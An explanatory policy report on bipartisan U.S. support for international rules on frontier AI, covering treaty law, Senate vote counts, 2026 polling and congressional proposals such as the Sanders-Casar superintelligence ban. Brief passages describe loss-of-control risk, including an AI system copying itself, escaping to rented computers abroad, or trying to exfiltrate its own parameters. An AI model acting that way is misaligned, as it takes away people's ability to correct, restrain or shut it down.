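# Bipartisan U.S. support for international rules on the most powerful AI systems: what such agreements could cover and what has been proposed

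## What are international rules on powerful AI, and how does the United States join them?

International rules on powerful AI are commitments between governments about how companies and states may build, test and use the most capable AI systems. They can range from a promise to keep talking to a binding ban on some kinds of development. They apply only to governments that have agreed to them, and each country has its own procedure for agreeing. In the United States, that procedure often requires votes from both parties.

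"Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and to the work of building them. "General-purpose" means that one system can write software, summarize a contract and plan a chemistry experiment, whereas older systems did one job each. Each system is built around a model, which is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers train the model by having computers process huge amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust the parameters to improve its outputs.

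Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, usually written as a power of ten. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), while 100,000 such chips running at full speed would need less than twelve days. Work on that scale takes a large data center and a lot of electricity, so it is hard to do unnoticed. That is one reason many proposals rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

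Some of the dangers that such rules address are familiar ones, such as a criminal using a model to break into a hospital's computers. Loss of control is a stranger one. The term means a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. It would not take malice on the system's part: a system that pursues a badly chosen goal, and that can copy itself and earn money, might be very hard to stop. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all mental tasks. (The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so the phrase in an official document may mean nothing so dramatic.)

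A model built in one country can do harm in another because a trained model is a file. Its developer can serve it to users anywhere, and a thief can copy it. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, cannot recall it after release. Malicious software written with a model's help can spread across borders over the internet, and a system that had escaped its developer's control could move to rented computers on another continent. American law applies to companies that operate in the United States but does little about laboratories elsewhere.

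An international agreement could require evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. It could go further and require licensing, so that nobody may train or release certain systems without official permission. A lighter agreement might only create an incident channel, a standing line through which governments alert each other to serious AI accidents or attacks. Anything stricter raises the question of verification, which is how the parties check that the others are complying. A government can impose export controls, which are national limits on selling AI chips and chip-making machines abroad, without any other country's agreement.

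### From talks to treaties

U.S. law offers several ways to make a commitment to another country. The table uses the categories in *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, which does legal and policy research for Congress. The table adds one category, plain dialogue, which is the least binding.

| Form | Who must consent in the United States | Does it bind? | How a later president can leave |
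| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue | The president | No | Stop attending |
| Political commitment | The president | Not legally | Drop it at will |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | The president | Yes | Alone |
| Executive agreement that both houses of Congress approve | Majorities in both houses, by ordinary legislation, and the president | Yes | Probably alone, unless the approving law restricts it |
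| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators present, and the president | Yes | Alone in recent practice, though the law is unsettled |

In international law, a "treaty" is any binding agreement between countries, but in U.S. law the word usually means only an agreement that needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. An advocate who calls for "an AI treaty" may mean either, and only an agreement in the narrower sense requires 67 votes.

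The U.S. government can hold talks with other governments without anyone's permission. It can also join them in a political commitment, which records what they intend to do but creates no legal duty. Such commitments can still be important. One example is the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 nations made promises on borders and human rights. In *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the Congressional Research Service reviewed the legal explanations that the State Department had published for such commitments through July 2026. Every explanation, including one for an understanding on the military use of AI, relied solely on the president's constitutional powers. The department must send Congress the texts of non-binding commitments that could significantly affect foreign policy. This requirement does not cover commitments made under the authorities of the Defense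 Department or the intelligence agencies, so the texts sent to Congress might not include a promise between two militaries about AI.

Executive agreements are binding, and they make up more than 90% of U.S. international agreements, by estimates that Mulligan cites. Some carry out an earlier treaty. Others rest on the president's constitutional powers alone, such as the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War. Agreements that rest on the president alone are weak in domestic law. Courts have held that a conflicting federal statute overrides them on matters that the Constitution gives to Congress. If a president signed an agreement promising that no American company would train a model above a certain size, the signature alone would not give any official the power to stop a company from doing so.

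An agreement approved by both houses of Congress, called a congressional-executive agreement, does not have this weakness because it has the same rank as a federal statute. Congress can authorize such an agreement in advance or vote on the finished text. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) was a congressional-executive agreement.

The president's representatives negotiate a treaty, the Senate votes on whether to consent to it, and the president then ratifies it. Senators can attach conditions to their consent, which the president must accept in order to ratify the treaty. For example, when Finland and Sweden joined NATO, the Senate required the president to certify certain matters. Senators worried about cheating on an AI treaty could likewise require the president to certify that its verification arrangements work.

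After the Senate consents to a treaty, the House may still have to act. Courts can apply some treaty provisions directly, but they cannot enforce others until Congress passes a law to carry them out. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed such a law, which federal prosecutors use to bring charges. Private companies build most frontier AI in the United States, so an agreement requiring licenses or evaluations would probably need a law too.

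No court has drawn the line between treaties and executive agreements, so it is unclear which form an AI agreement would have to take. When opponents of NAFTA argued that it should have gone to the Senate as a treaty, a federal appeals court declined to decide, saying the question belonged to the elected branches. Scholars disagree too. Some regard approval by both houses of Congress as a complete substitute for a treaty, while John Yoo, a law professor, has argued that some subjects, including arms control, require a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

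The State Department's own list of factors includes how far a commitment involves risks for the whole nation, whether it is meant to affect state laws, whether it needs new legislation, what past practice has been and what Congress prefers. Several of these factors would point toward a treaty, or at least a role for Congress, for a strict limit on frontier AI, but not for an incident channel.

Arms control law could matter too. A 1961 act, as amended, generally bars the government from limiting American armaments "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or further legislation. The Senate has added declarations to several arms control treaties insisting that such limits be made by treaty. Practice has been a little looser. Both houses of Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic offensive arms as a stopgap. Congress had no reason in 1961 to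 consider whether a general-purpose AI model counts as an armament. A president who wanted to accept a cap on training without consulting Congress would have to argue that such a model is not one.

### Counting votes in the new Senate

The Constitution lets the president make treaties "provided two-thirds of the Senators present concur," as quoted in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026). If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, so any 34 senators can block it.

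The November 2026 elections gave Democrats 56 Senate seats, including two held by independents who caucus with them, and Republicans 44, according to the Associated Press count that Hanson (2026) reported in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*. A treaty supported by every Democrat would still need 11 Republicans, a quarter of their senators, and one supported by every Republican would need 23 Democrats, about two in five. Absences reduce the number of votes needed only slightly, to 63 if 94 senators are present.

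Approval by both houses takes fewer votes, but neither party can pass a bill alone. Most bills need only a simple majority to pass the Senate, but ending debate on them normally takes 60 votes. Democrats would therefore need four Republicans, as Stevenson calculated in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, and Republicans would need 16 Democrats. The bill must also pass the House, where NBC News estimates 259 Democrats and 176 Republicans. If every member voted, a united Republican party would be 42 votes short of a majority.

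An AI agreement that could win 60 Senate votes might come close to winning 67. Sarah Binder, a political scientist who studies the Senate, told Stevenson that a bill written to win four Republicans might have to change enough to attract a dozen or more, because few senators are near the ideological center. She was talking about legislation in general, so this may not hold for AI.

Congress cannot start a negotiation, though. The Supreme Court has described the power to negotiate treaties as the president's alone, and Donald Trump, a Republican, is president until January 2029. Any agreement that goes through Congress before then needs a Republican president to negotiate it and a good number of Democrats to approve it.

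### How a later president can leave

Support in both parties also matters after an agreement takes effect, because leaving is much easier than joining. The Paris Agreement on climate change never went to the Senate. President Obama joined it, President Trump left, President Biden rejoined and President Trump left again.

A treaty offers less protection against this than the two-thirds vote might suggest. The Senate unanimously approved the United Nations climate convention in 1992, but in January 2026 the Trump administration announced U.S. withdrawal from it without consulting the Senate. Nevitt and Patel expect that decision to stand.

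The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. Presidents and Congress usually shared the decision to end treaties in the 19th century, but presidents increasingly made it alone in the 20th. When members of Congress sued, courts dismissed the cases without ruling on who was right. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, argues that leaving a treaty should require the same kind of approval as joining it, but no court has adopted that rule.

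A 2023 law forbids the president to withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty, which established NATO, without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. It appears to be the first ban of its kind, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). The law conflicts with a 2020 Justice Department opinion that only the president has the power to withdraw from treaties and that Congress cannot restrict it. Courts have not settled the question, and it is unclear whether anyone could show the personal injury needed to sue. Congress could attach a similar ban to an AI agreement, but it would be just as uncertain whether the ban would hold.

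For agreements that both houses approve, the Justice Department took a milder position in 2018, saying the president may withdraw unless the approving statute restricts it. The law under which the United States joined the World Health Organization, for instance, provides for one year's notice. Agreements themselves often set notice periods, and the North Atlantic Treaty also requires a year. A large frontier AI training run can take weeks or months, so a year's notice would give the other parties time to react, but it would also hold a government to limits for a year after it had stopped supporting them.

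Congress can also undo a commitment, because under American law a later statute overrides an earlier treaty. The United States would still have a duty to the other countries and would be in breach of it, according to *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, a guide from the American Society of International Law. A foreign government weighing an AI agreement with Washington therefore has reason to consider the other party and its likely candidates as well as the current president.

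### Three kinds of support

Saying that Americans or members of Congress "support AI rules" may mean any of three things, and each requires a different legal step.

Supporting rules at home, talks with China, and a binding international agreement are three different positions. Rules at home are American laws on companies that operate in the United States, and they take an ordinary bill or action by a state. The president can start or end talks with China without any vote. Under a binding international agreement, the United States would accept limits that it could not ignore without breaking its word, in exchange for similar limits on others.

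A person can hold one of these views and reject another. A senator might vote for mandatory evaluations of American models but oppose a treaty because China would cheat on it. Another might refuse any limit on American companies unless Chinese companies accept the same one, and so would probably vote against the domestic bill but might vote for the treaty. Someone else might favor talks only to exchange warnings about accidents, without wanting any limits. A large majority for AI safety laws is therefore weak evidence that 67 senators would consent to a treaty, and a president's willingness to meet Chinese officials is even weaker evidence.

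Support for a binding agreement also depends more on its terms than support for the other two does. Voters who favor "an international agreement" in the abstract can turn against it once they learn that foreign inspectors would visit American data centers or that China had not joined.

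## Do voters in both parties want an international agreement?

Many polls from 2026 show that most voters in both parties want the government to regulate AI at home. There is much less evidence that they want an international agreement. Pollsters have seldom asked about one, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. When Fox News asked voters to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting alone, most Democrats chose coordinating and most Republicans chose acting alone.

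### Fear of AI and fear of falling behind

In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63% of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). But they were split on whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and perhaps falling behind. Many, particularly Trump voters, prioritized keeping a lead over China and other countries.

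Most Americans choose caution when a poll question doesn't mention other countries. CBS News' poll report *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026) gave adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Of those adults, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated.

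In the same poll, 91% said it was very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. Respondents also favored, by 86% to 9%, making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The poll followed a round of warnings about rogue AI agents, so some of the worry may have been new. But 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, nearly the same share as in March.

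In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans said AI was moving too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). About three quarters of Democrats said "too fast," compared with about half of Republicans. The parties were closer in an Economist/YouGov poll of May 29 to June 1, in which 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). Trump's public opposition to a slowdown may have moved some Republicans by October, but the results could also differ because the two pollsters reached different people.

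About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, which mattered more to Republicans. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults on June 22–28, similarly found that 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats (each group includes independents who lean toward the party).

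### Support for rules at home

In a Fox News survey of 1,002 registered voters, conducted May 15–18 by a Democratic and a Republican polling firm, 80% thought AI regulation should put protecting the public first, while 19% chose promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Protection was the priority for 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans. In a March Vanderbilt University poll, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to favor regulating AI, by 61% to 56% (Axios, 2026, *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*).

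Advocacy groups find the same thing. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation of advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on June 10–11 and published the full questions in *AI Crosstabs* (2026). One question gave arguments for and against a bill that would require safety tests before the release of the most powerful systems. Voters supported the bill by 71% to 13%, with 72% support in each party. The institute has reason to pick favorable questions and publicize favorable answers, but these results agree with those of pollsters that have no stake.

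### Questions about other countries

Far fewer poll questions concern rules beyond American law. Fox News and the AI Policy Institute each asked one in the same surveys. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), another advocacy group, commissioned the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), in which the polling firm Morning Consult asked 750 Republican voters on May 8–10 about a deal with China. Researchers at the University of Maryland asked about a treaty, but it concerned lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets on their own, not frontier AI in general.

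| Question, in short | Poll | All | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Should the U.S. coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, or act independently? | Fox News, in Balara | 51% coordinate, 49% act independently | About 60% coordinate | About 60% act independently |
| Should the U.S. work with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI? | AI Policy Institute | 55% support, 26% oppose | 55% support, 28% oppose | 49% support, 33% oppose |
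| Should Trump negotiate an agreement in which China accepts American AI rules? | ARI | Not asked | Not asked | 77% support, 9% oppose |
| Should the U.S. work for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it? | University of Maryland | 74% favor | 77% favor | 75% favor |

The Fox News result matters most because the pollster had no stake in the answer and asked voters in both parties. It also shows that support for domestic rules does not extend to international ones. If 77% of Republicans put protecting the public first and about 60% want the United States to act independently, then at least a third of Republicans must hold both views, preferring American rules to international ones.

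Still, about four in ten Republicans preferred coordination. In the Senate elected in November 2026, a treaty backed by all 56 Democrats would need the votes of 11 of the 44 Republicans. A party split this way would not necessarily block a treaty, although senators do not vote in proportion to their voters' views.

Respondents favored cooperation more in the AI Policy Institute's poll, and the wording probably explains part of the difference. The question compared the standards to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety, and its argument in favor mentioned coordinating with allies. China appeared only in the argument against, as an adversary that would continue without restrictions. The question therefore measures support for common standards among friendly countries more than support for an agreement with China. Its alternative was to "oppose" cooperation, whereas Fox News offered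 acting independently, which someone can prefer without objecting to cooperation.

Even so, international standards had less support than domestic rules. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's summary of the survey, reports 59% to 78% support across eight questions on federal oversight. Shared international standards got 55%, with 19% of voters not sure. Support was 64% among college graduates and 49% among everyone else. The six-point gap between Democrats and Republicans could be due to chance, since a sample of about 350 people from each party has a margin of error of roughly seven points.

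ARI's figure of 77% Republican support for a deal with China came from a heavily leading question. ARI told voters that Trump could "force" China "to agree to American rules" on AI, listed benefits such as keeping AI away from nuclear weapons, and gave no argument against a deal. Only China made concessions in the deal ARI described. Any agreement that China would sign would presumably limit the United States too, and ARI did not ask about that. The answers do suggest that Republicans have no objection in principle to their own president negotiating with Beijing about AI.

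The Maryland survey is the best evidence that Republicans will accept a binding treaty on at least some uses of AI. It presented arguments for and against, including that a ban could give an advantage to enemies who used such weapons anyway. Large majorities in both parties still favored the treaty and an agency to enforce it, although overall support had slipped from 81% in 2024. But a ban on one kind of weapon is easier to picture than limits on general-purpose AI, and it would not restrict most commercial AI.

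Voters also seem open to stopping superintelligence by law. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), an article on the progressive news site Common Dreams, reported majority support for a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. An American law would not by itself bind China, so this result does not measure support for a mutual ban.

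### Whom would Americans trust?

In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle of RAND, a policy research organization, asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. The choices included the U.S. government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership and a multinational partnership. They ran the survey in March and April 2025, before much of the recent alarm about AI.

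"None of the above" was the most popular answer. More than half of the people who chose another answer picked one of the two kinds of partnership. That is encouraging for supporters of international bodies, but the figure includes purely domestic partnerships as well as multinational ones, and people can trust a body to run AI systems without wanting a treaty.

The researchers estimated which attitudes went with which choice, holding age, sex and income constant. For each extra point that people gave the importance of monitoring AI on a ten-point scale, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" were about 23% higher. For each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership, the odds of choosing the U.S. government were about 14% higher, with no clear change in the odds of choosing the multinational option. The analysis did not include party, but the Pew results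 suggest that Republicans put more weight on competition.

### What happens when a question mentions China

Two questions from 2026 show how much wording affects the answers of Trump's supporters. An online survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15–16, published as *Trump and AI* (2026) without a named sponsor, included the question "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Republicans chose safety over innovation by 73% to 18%. The question did not mention China or a downside to either answer.

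A Politico poll in May offered two options, each with a stated drawback: making sure AI is safe and well regulated, even if that means China develops it faster, or developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reports that Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement split evenly, with 42% choosing each option, while 54% of his other voters still chose safety. The two polls sampled somewhat different groups four months apart, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of stating the drawbacks. But safety led by 55 points in one poll and tied in the other, a difference large enough to take seriously.

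The risk of losing to China seems to matter more to voters than the mention of China. In a Fox News poll that Balara (2025) reported, 8 in 10 voters favored developing AI carefully, and only 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly "to stay ahead of countries like China." The question's wording included China but not the possibility that being careful would mean losing to it.

The polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters on April 3–7 about stricter AI rules that might hand the lead to China. A majority preferred the stricter rules, as Swartz (2026) reported in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them favored the rules than opposed them. The firm's 2025 survey had also found majority support for keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress. Voters want both stricter rules and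 a lead over China, so poll results depend on how pollsters ask them to choose between the two.

Asking about losing the lead also presupposes that the United States is ahead in AI, but few Americans think it is. In a Pew survey, 12% said the United States was more advanced than China, 36% said China was ahead, and 33% were not sure. Even among Republicans, 30% said China was ahead and 17% said the United States was.

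A bigger problem with these trade-off questions is that they describe the United States restraining itself while China carries on, whereas an international agreement would aim to restrain both. A voter who opposes the United States slowing down alone might well accept it if China did the same. A split over falling behind is therefore weak evidence against an agreement.

### How firm are these opinions?

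Wording can change answers even when China is not involved. The AI Policy Institute twice asked about the same temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's. The ban drew 63% support when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety measures. Republican support fell from 56% to 18% and Democratic support from 73% to 26%. A poll that offers only a ban or no regulation will find a majority for the ban, which readers could mistake for majority support for a global pause.

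Most people have not thought much about AI policy. *Trump and AI* reports that 42% of Republicans had no opinion on how the president was handling AI, while nearly all had an opinion on how he was doing his job. Opinions formed while answering a survey can shift quickly once politicians take sides, and elected officials can usually ignore them with little political risk. An international AI agreement is even more remote to most people than domestic AI policy.

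Survey respondents also tend to agree with statements put to them, a habit researchers call acquiescence bias. The AI Policy Institute's three agree-or-disagree statements about controlling AI drew 82% to 86% agreement, more than any of its eight questions on oversight. The statements covered different things from the questions, so bias may not explain the whole difference. Quinnipiac's 91% has a related weakness, because respondents could call guardrails "important" without giving anything up.

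In the frontier AI questions above, pollsters did not ask voters whether they would accept a specific limit on American companies in exchange for the same limit on Chinese ones, or what the U.S. government should do if China cheated. Whether voters would support a binding agreement on frontier AI is therefore mostly a guess. By contrast, different pollsters have repeatedly found support for domestic safety rules in both parties.

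Republican support may depend on who negotiates. About 40% of Republicans told Fox News they wanted to coordinate with other countries, but 77% told ARI they would back Trump in making a deal with China. The loaded wording explains much of that gap. If the president's name explains some of it too, an agreement Trump negotiated could win over Republican voters who would reject the same text from a Democrat.

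## What have Republicans and Democrats in Congress proposed?

Members of both parties in Congress have said the United States should talk to China about AI. The calls for an agreement to limit AI development have come from Democrats and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them. Republicans who favor talks either want them to cover less or haven't said what an agreement should contain. Bipartisan AI bills that involve other countries have mostly aimed to keep China from getting chips or to set standards with friendly governments.

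### Two letters before the September summit

On September 23, 2026, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wrote to Trump asking him to negotiate a formal agreement with China on frontier AI. They sent the letter a day before he was due to meet Chinese President Xi Jinping in Washington. The senators wanted the talks to cover standards for developing and testing models, oversight and monitoring, human control of autonomous systems, and technical ways to verify any agreement, according to the Senate Commerce Committee Democrats' press release *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

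The senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI, according to *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency IANS. They presented the pause as one way to keep AI from helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Their model was the nuclear arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which included ways to check compliance despite the countries' differences. They were particularly worried about military AI and wanted people to keep meaningful control over it.

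The senators did not want the United States to wait for a deal before adopting its own rules. They considered both American and Chinese safeguards too weak. The United States had a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models before release. China reportedly required testing and registration for some AI applications, but the senators were not sure how consistently it applied those rules.

The "formal agreement" the signers requested could be a treaty, an executive agreement or even a political commitment, and they asked the president to consider a pause, which is milder than asking him to propose one. Seventeen of the 47 senators then in the Democratic caucus signed, so the letter does not show that most Senate Democrats wanted a pause. The other 30 may well have agreed with it, since senators skip letters for many reasons.

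House Democrats had asked for less five days earlier. Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera, Sara Jacobs and 26 colleagues wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to request a sustained dialogue with China on AI safety. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists four aims:

- shared safety standards and "red lines," meaning things that neither country's AI should do
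- a standing crisis channel for AI emergencies and for reporting anomalous events
- action on the spread of advanced AI capabilities to third parties
- contact between American and Chinese researchers on AI safety

The representatives argued that the two countries building the most capable AI had no reliable way to warn each other of danger. They wanted a "focused and practical" dialogue to reduce miscalculation and deal with dangers neither country could manage alone. A crisis channel would not restrict what companies build, but red lines might, depending on how the two governments defined them and whether they were binding.

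Representative Ro Khanna of California went further than the House letter by calling for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards," according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Khanna is the top Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, so at least one member who specializes in competition with China supports such a deal.

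Some of these members will soon have more influence, because Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and the senior Democrat on a committee usually then becomes its chair. Meeks is the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, and Maria Cantwell of Washington, who signed the Van Hollen letter, is the senior Democrat on Senate Commerce. As chairs, they could hold hearings on an agreement and question officials about the talks, although Trump would still decide whether to negotiate.

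### Sanders's treaty and the bill to ban superintelligence

Sen. Bernie Sanders has called for a treaty banning superintelligence. In April 2026, he convened American and Chinese scientists at the Capitol, who warned that the world was "woefully unprepared" for the threats from uncontrolled AI development, according to his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. In that statement, issued on May 11, shortly before Trump met Xi in Beijing, he urged the two leaders to let scientists share technical information and draw up red lines, to ensure that AI models are safe and effective, and to make progress toward such a treaty. He cited Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's nuclear negotiations as the precedent.

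In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas put the same goal into a bill. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval to deploy advanced systems. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

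The bill would also make it U.S. policy to pursue "international agreements, allied coordination, and policies such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by sponsors Sanders and Casar. Roll Call reported that the new department would have to work with the State Department on such agreements.

A clause like this can direct a president to seek an agreement but cannot ensure that one is reached. Because the Constitution gives the president the power to negotiate, a president who opposed a ban could probably comply by holding a few half-hearted meetings. The clause would be unnecessary if the president wanted a ban, though it would show foreign governments that Congress supported the idea.

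American companies would have to stop whether or not China agreed to anything. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. He responded that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is an argument for regulation, but it doesn't address the concern of people who would accept a mandatory pause in both countries but fear one in the United States alone.

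The definition could also be hard to negotiate. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that would far exceed people. The summary covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban would therefore apply to AI that only equaled people at many tasks. Negotiators would have to agree on how many tasks make a "broad range" while companies argued about whether their existing products qualified.

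Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Bills that have not passed expire when a new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors would have to introduce it again. The Democratic majority will help them get a hearing, but it will not give them the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate or the president's signature.

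Sanders has also proposed a way to influence other countries without negotiating. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of AI data centers until national safeguards are in place. The bill would also restrict exports of AI computing equipment to countries that lack similar protections, Converge Digest reported. This would give countries that want American chips a reason to adopt similar rules, though China would have less of one than most because it is building its own chip industry.

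### What Republicans want from talks

Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, wrote to Bessent, Rubio and three other officials on May 13, the week of the Beijing summit. He called it "wholly appropriate" to discuss AI with China but naive to seek a "grand bargain" or an equivalent of arms control (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight*, 2026). He argued that China's leaders have a long record of deceiving other governments and breaking commitments, and that compliance would be harder to monitor for AI than for nuclear weapons, where adversaries have often cheated anyway.

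Banks suggested that, in choosing subjects for an agreement, it is worth asking China to match any U.S. policy that would serve American security even if China cheated.

If Congress required American companies to protect their models from theft, the United States would benefit whatever China did, so American officials could reasonably ask China to protect its models too. A mutual pause would fail the test, because Banks believes the United States must keep and extend its lead, and a pause would shrink that lead if China secretly kept developing AI. The test rules out any deal in which each country gives something up only because the other does, which includes much of arms control. It allows agreements on warning about accidents and on keeping dangerous models away from terrorists.

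He objects to arms control, but he takes the danger seriously. He wrote that it was unresolved whether people can keep powerful AI systems under control, and that companies were pursuing superintelligence without the scientific understanding to address its risks. He asked whether the government should require companies to report certain incidents immediately, such as an AI system trying to copy its own parameters out of the company's computers. He also questioned whether voluntary agreements with the companies were strong enough. On domestic rules, he is closer to many Democrats than his views on China would suggest.

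The sharpest disagreement may be over AI that can do AI research. Banks described as perhaps the most important threshold in the field the point at which systems outperform people at making AI breakthroughs, and so lead to ever more powerful systems. He wrote that America must reach it before China. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, has instead suggested considering a ban on "Recursive Self-Improvement," in which AI systems improve themselves, to stop them from advancing beyond human control.

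Senator James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, has sounded more open to an agreement. After the Beijing summit, he told Semafor that he supported the administration's plan for talks and that they should discuss parameters so that there would be "some kind of international agreement." He did not say what the agreement should require. Bessent had said the talks were meant to develop best practices for keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors," such as terrorists and criminals. An agreement on that subject might satisfy Lankford without limiting what either government or its companies could build.

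### Disagreements among Democrats

Some Democrats are more skeptical of talks than Lankford. Andy Kim of New Jersey, a former diplomat, told Semafor that he was open to them but needed details. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut said he would be "very wary." He doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought a channel for talks would probably lead to intellectual property theft.

Blumenthal is one of the Senate's most active supporters of domestic AI regulation. In 2025, he and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to put advanced systems through a federal testing program before release. They were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). In May, Blumenthal supported strict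 rules at home but distrusted talks with China, though he may have changed his mind about China since then. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act are also proposals for American law.

Democrats also disagree about how to use chips. On the day of the Van Hollen letter, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer urged Trump at a news conference to keep advanced AI technology out of China. He accused Trump of having "negotiated away our export controls," as Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported. The White House replied that its controls were the most rigorous in modern history, though it had loosened some to let American companies sell certain chips in China.

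A member of Congress can want both tight export controls and an AI agreement. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts signed the Van Hollen letter and, appearing beside Schumer, said that Congress should set export policy by law rather than leave it to talks with China. This would remove export controls as a bargaining chip. If China asked for easier access to American hardware in return for accepting limits on AI, a president who agreed would probably face objections from Democrats who had asked for the negotiation.

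By November, Van Hollen and Schumer were rivals for Senate majority leader. On November 19, Hickenlooper wrote to both of them to ask for a "day-one plan" on AI (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026). He wanted independent evaluations, measures against cyber and biological threats, clear rules to hold companies accountable, and perhaps a select committee on AI. He did not ask for an international agreement, though one of them had just led the call for one, which suggests that it was not among Hickenlooper's first priorities.

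In December, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building new data centers and selling powerful chips to China, according to *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026). Pausing chip sales would slow China down without requiring its consent, which partly answers the objection that a pause at home would give China the lead. How much it would slow China depends on how many chips Chinese companies can make themselves or smuggle in. Slotkin also wants a bipartisan committee of both chambers on AI safety, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress set up in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology.

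### What the two parties have written together

Senators Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a resolution in November 2025 that treats Chinese progress in frontier AI as a threat. It describes a lack of computing power as China's main constraint and declares that American companies must build the world's most powerful supercomputers and next-generation models in the United States (Office of Sen. Coons, 2025). It also calls for exporting American chips, cloud services and models to allies while restricting China's access to the most advanced technology. Two more Democrats and two more Republicans cosponsored it.

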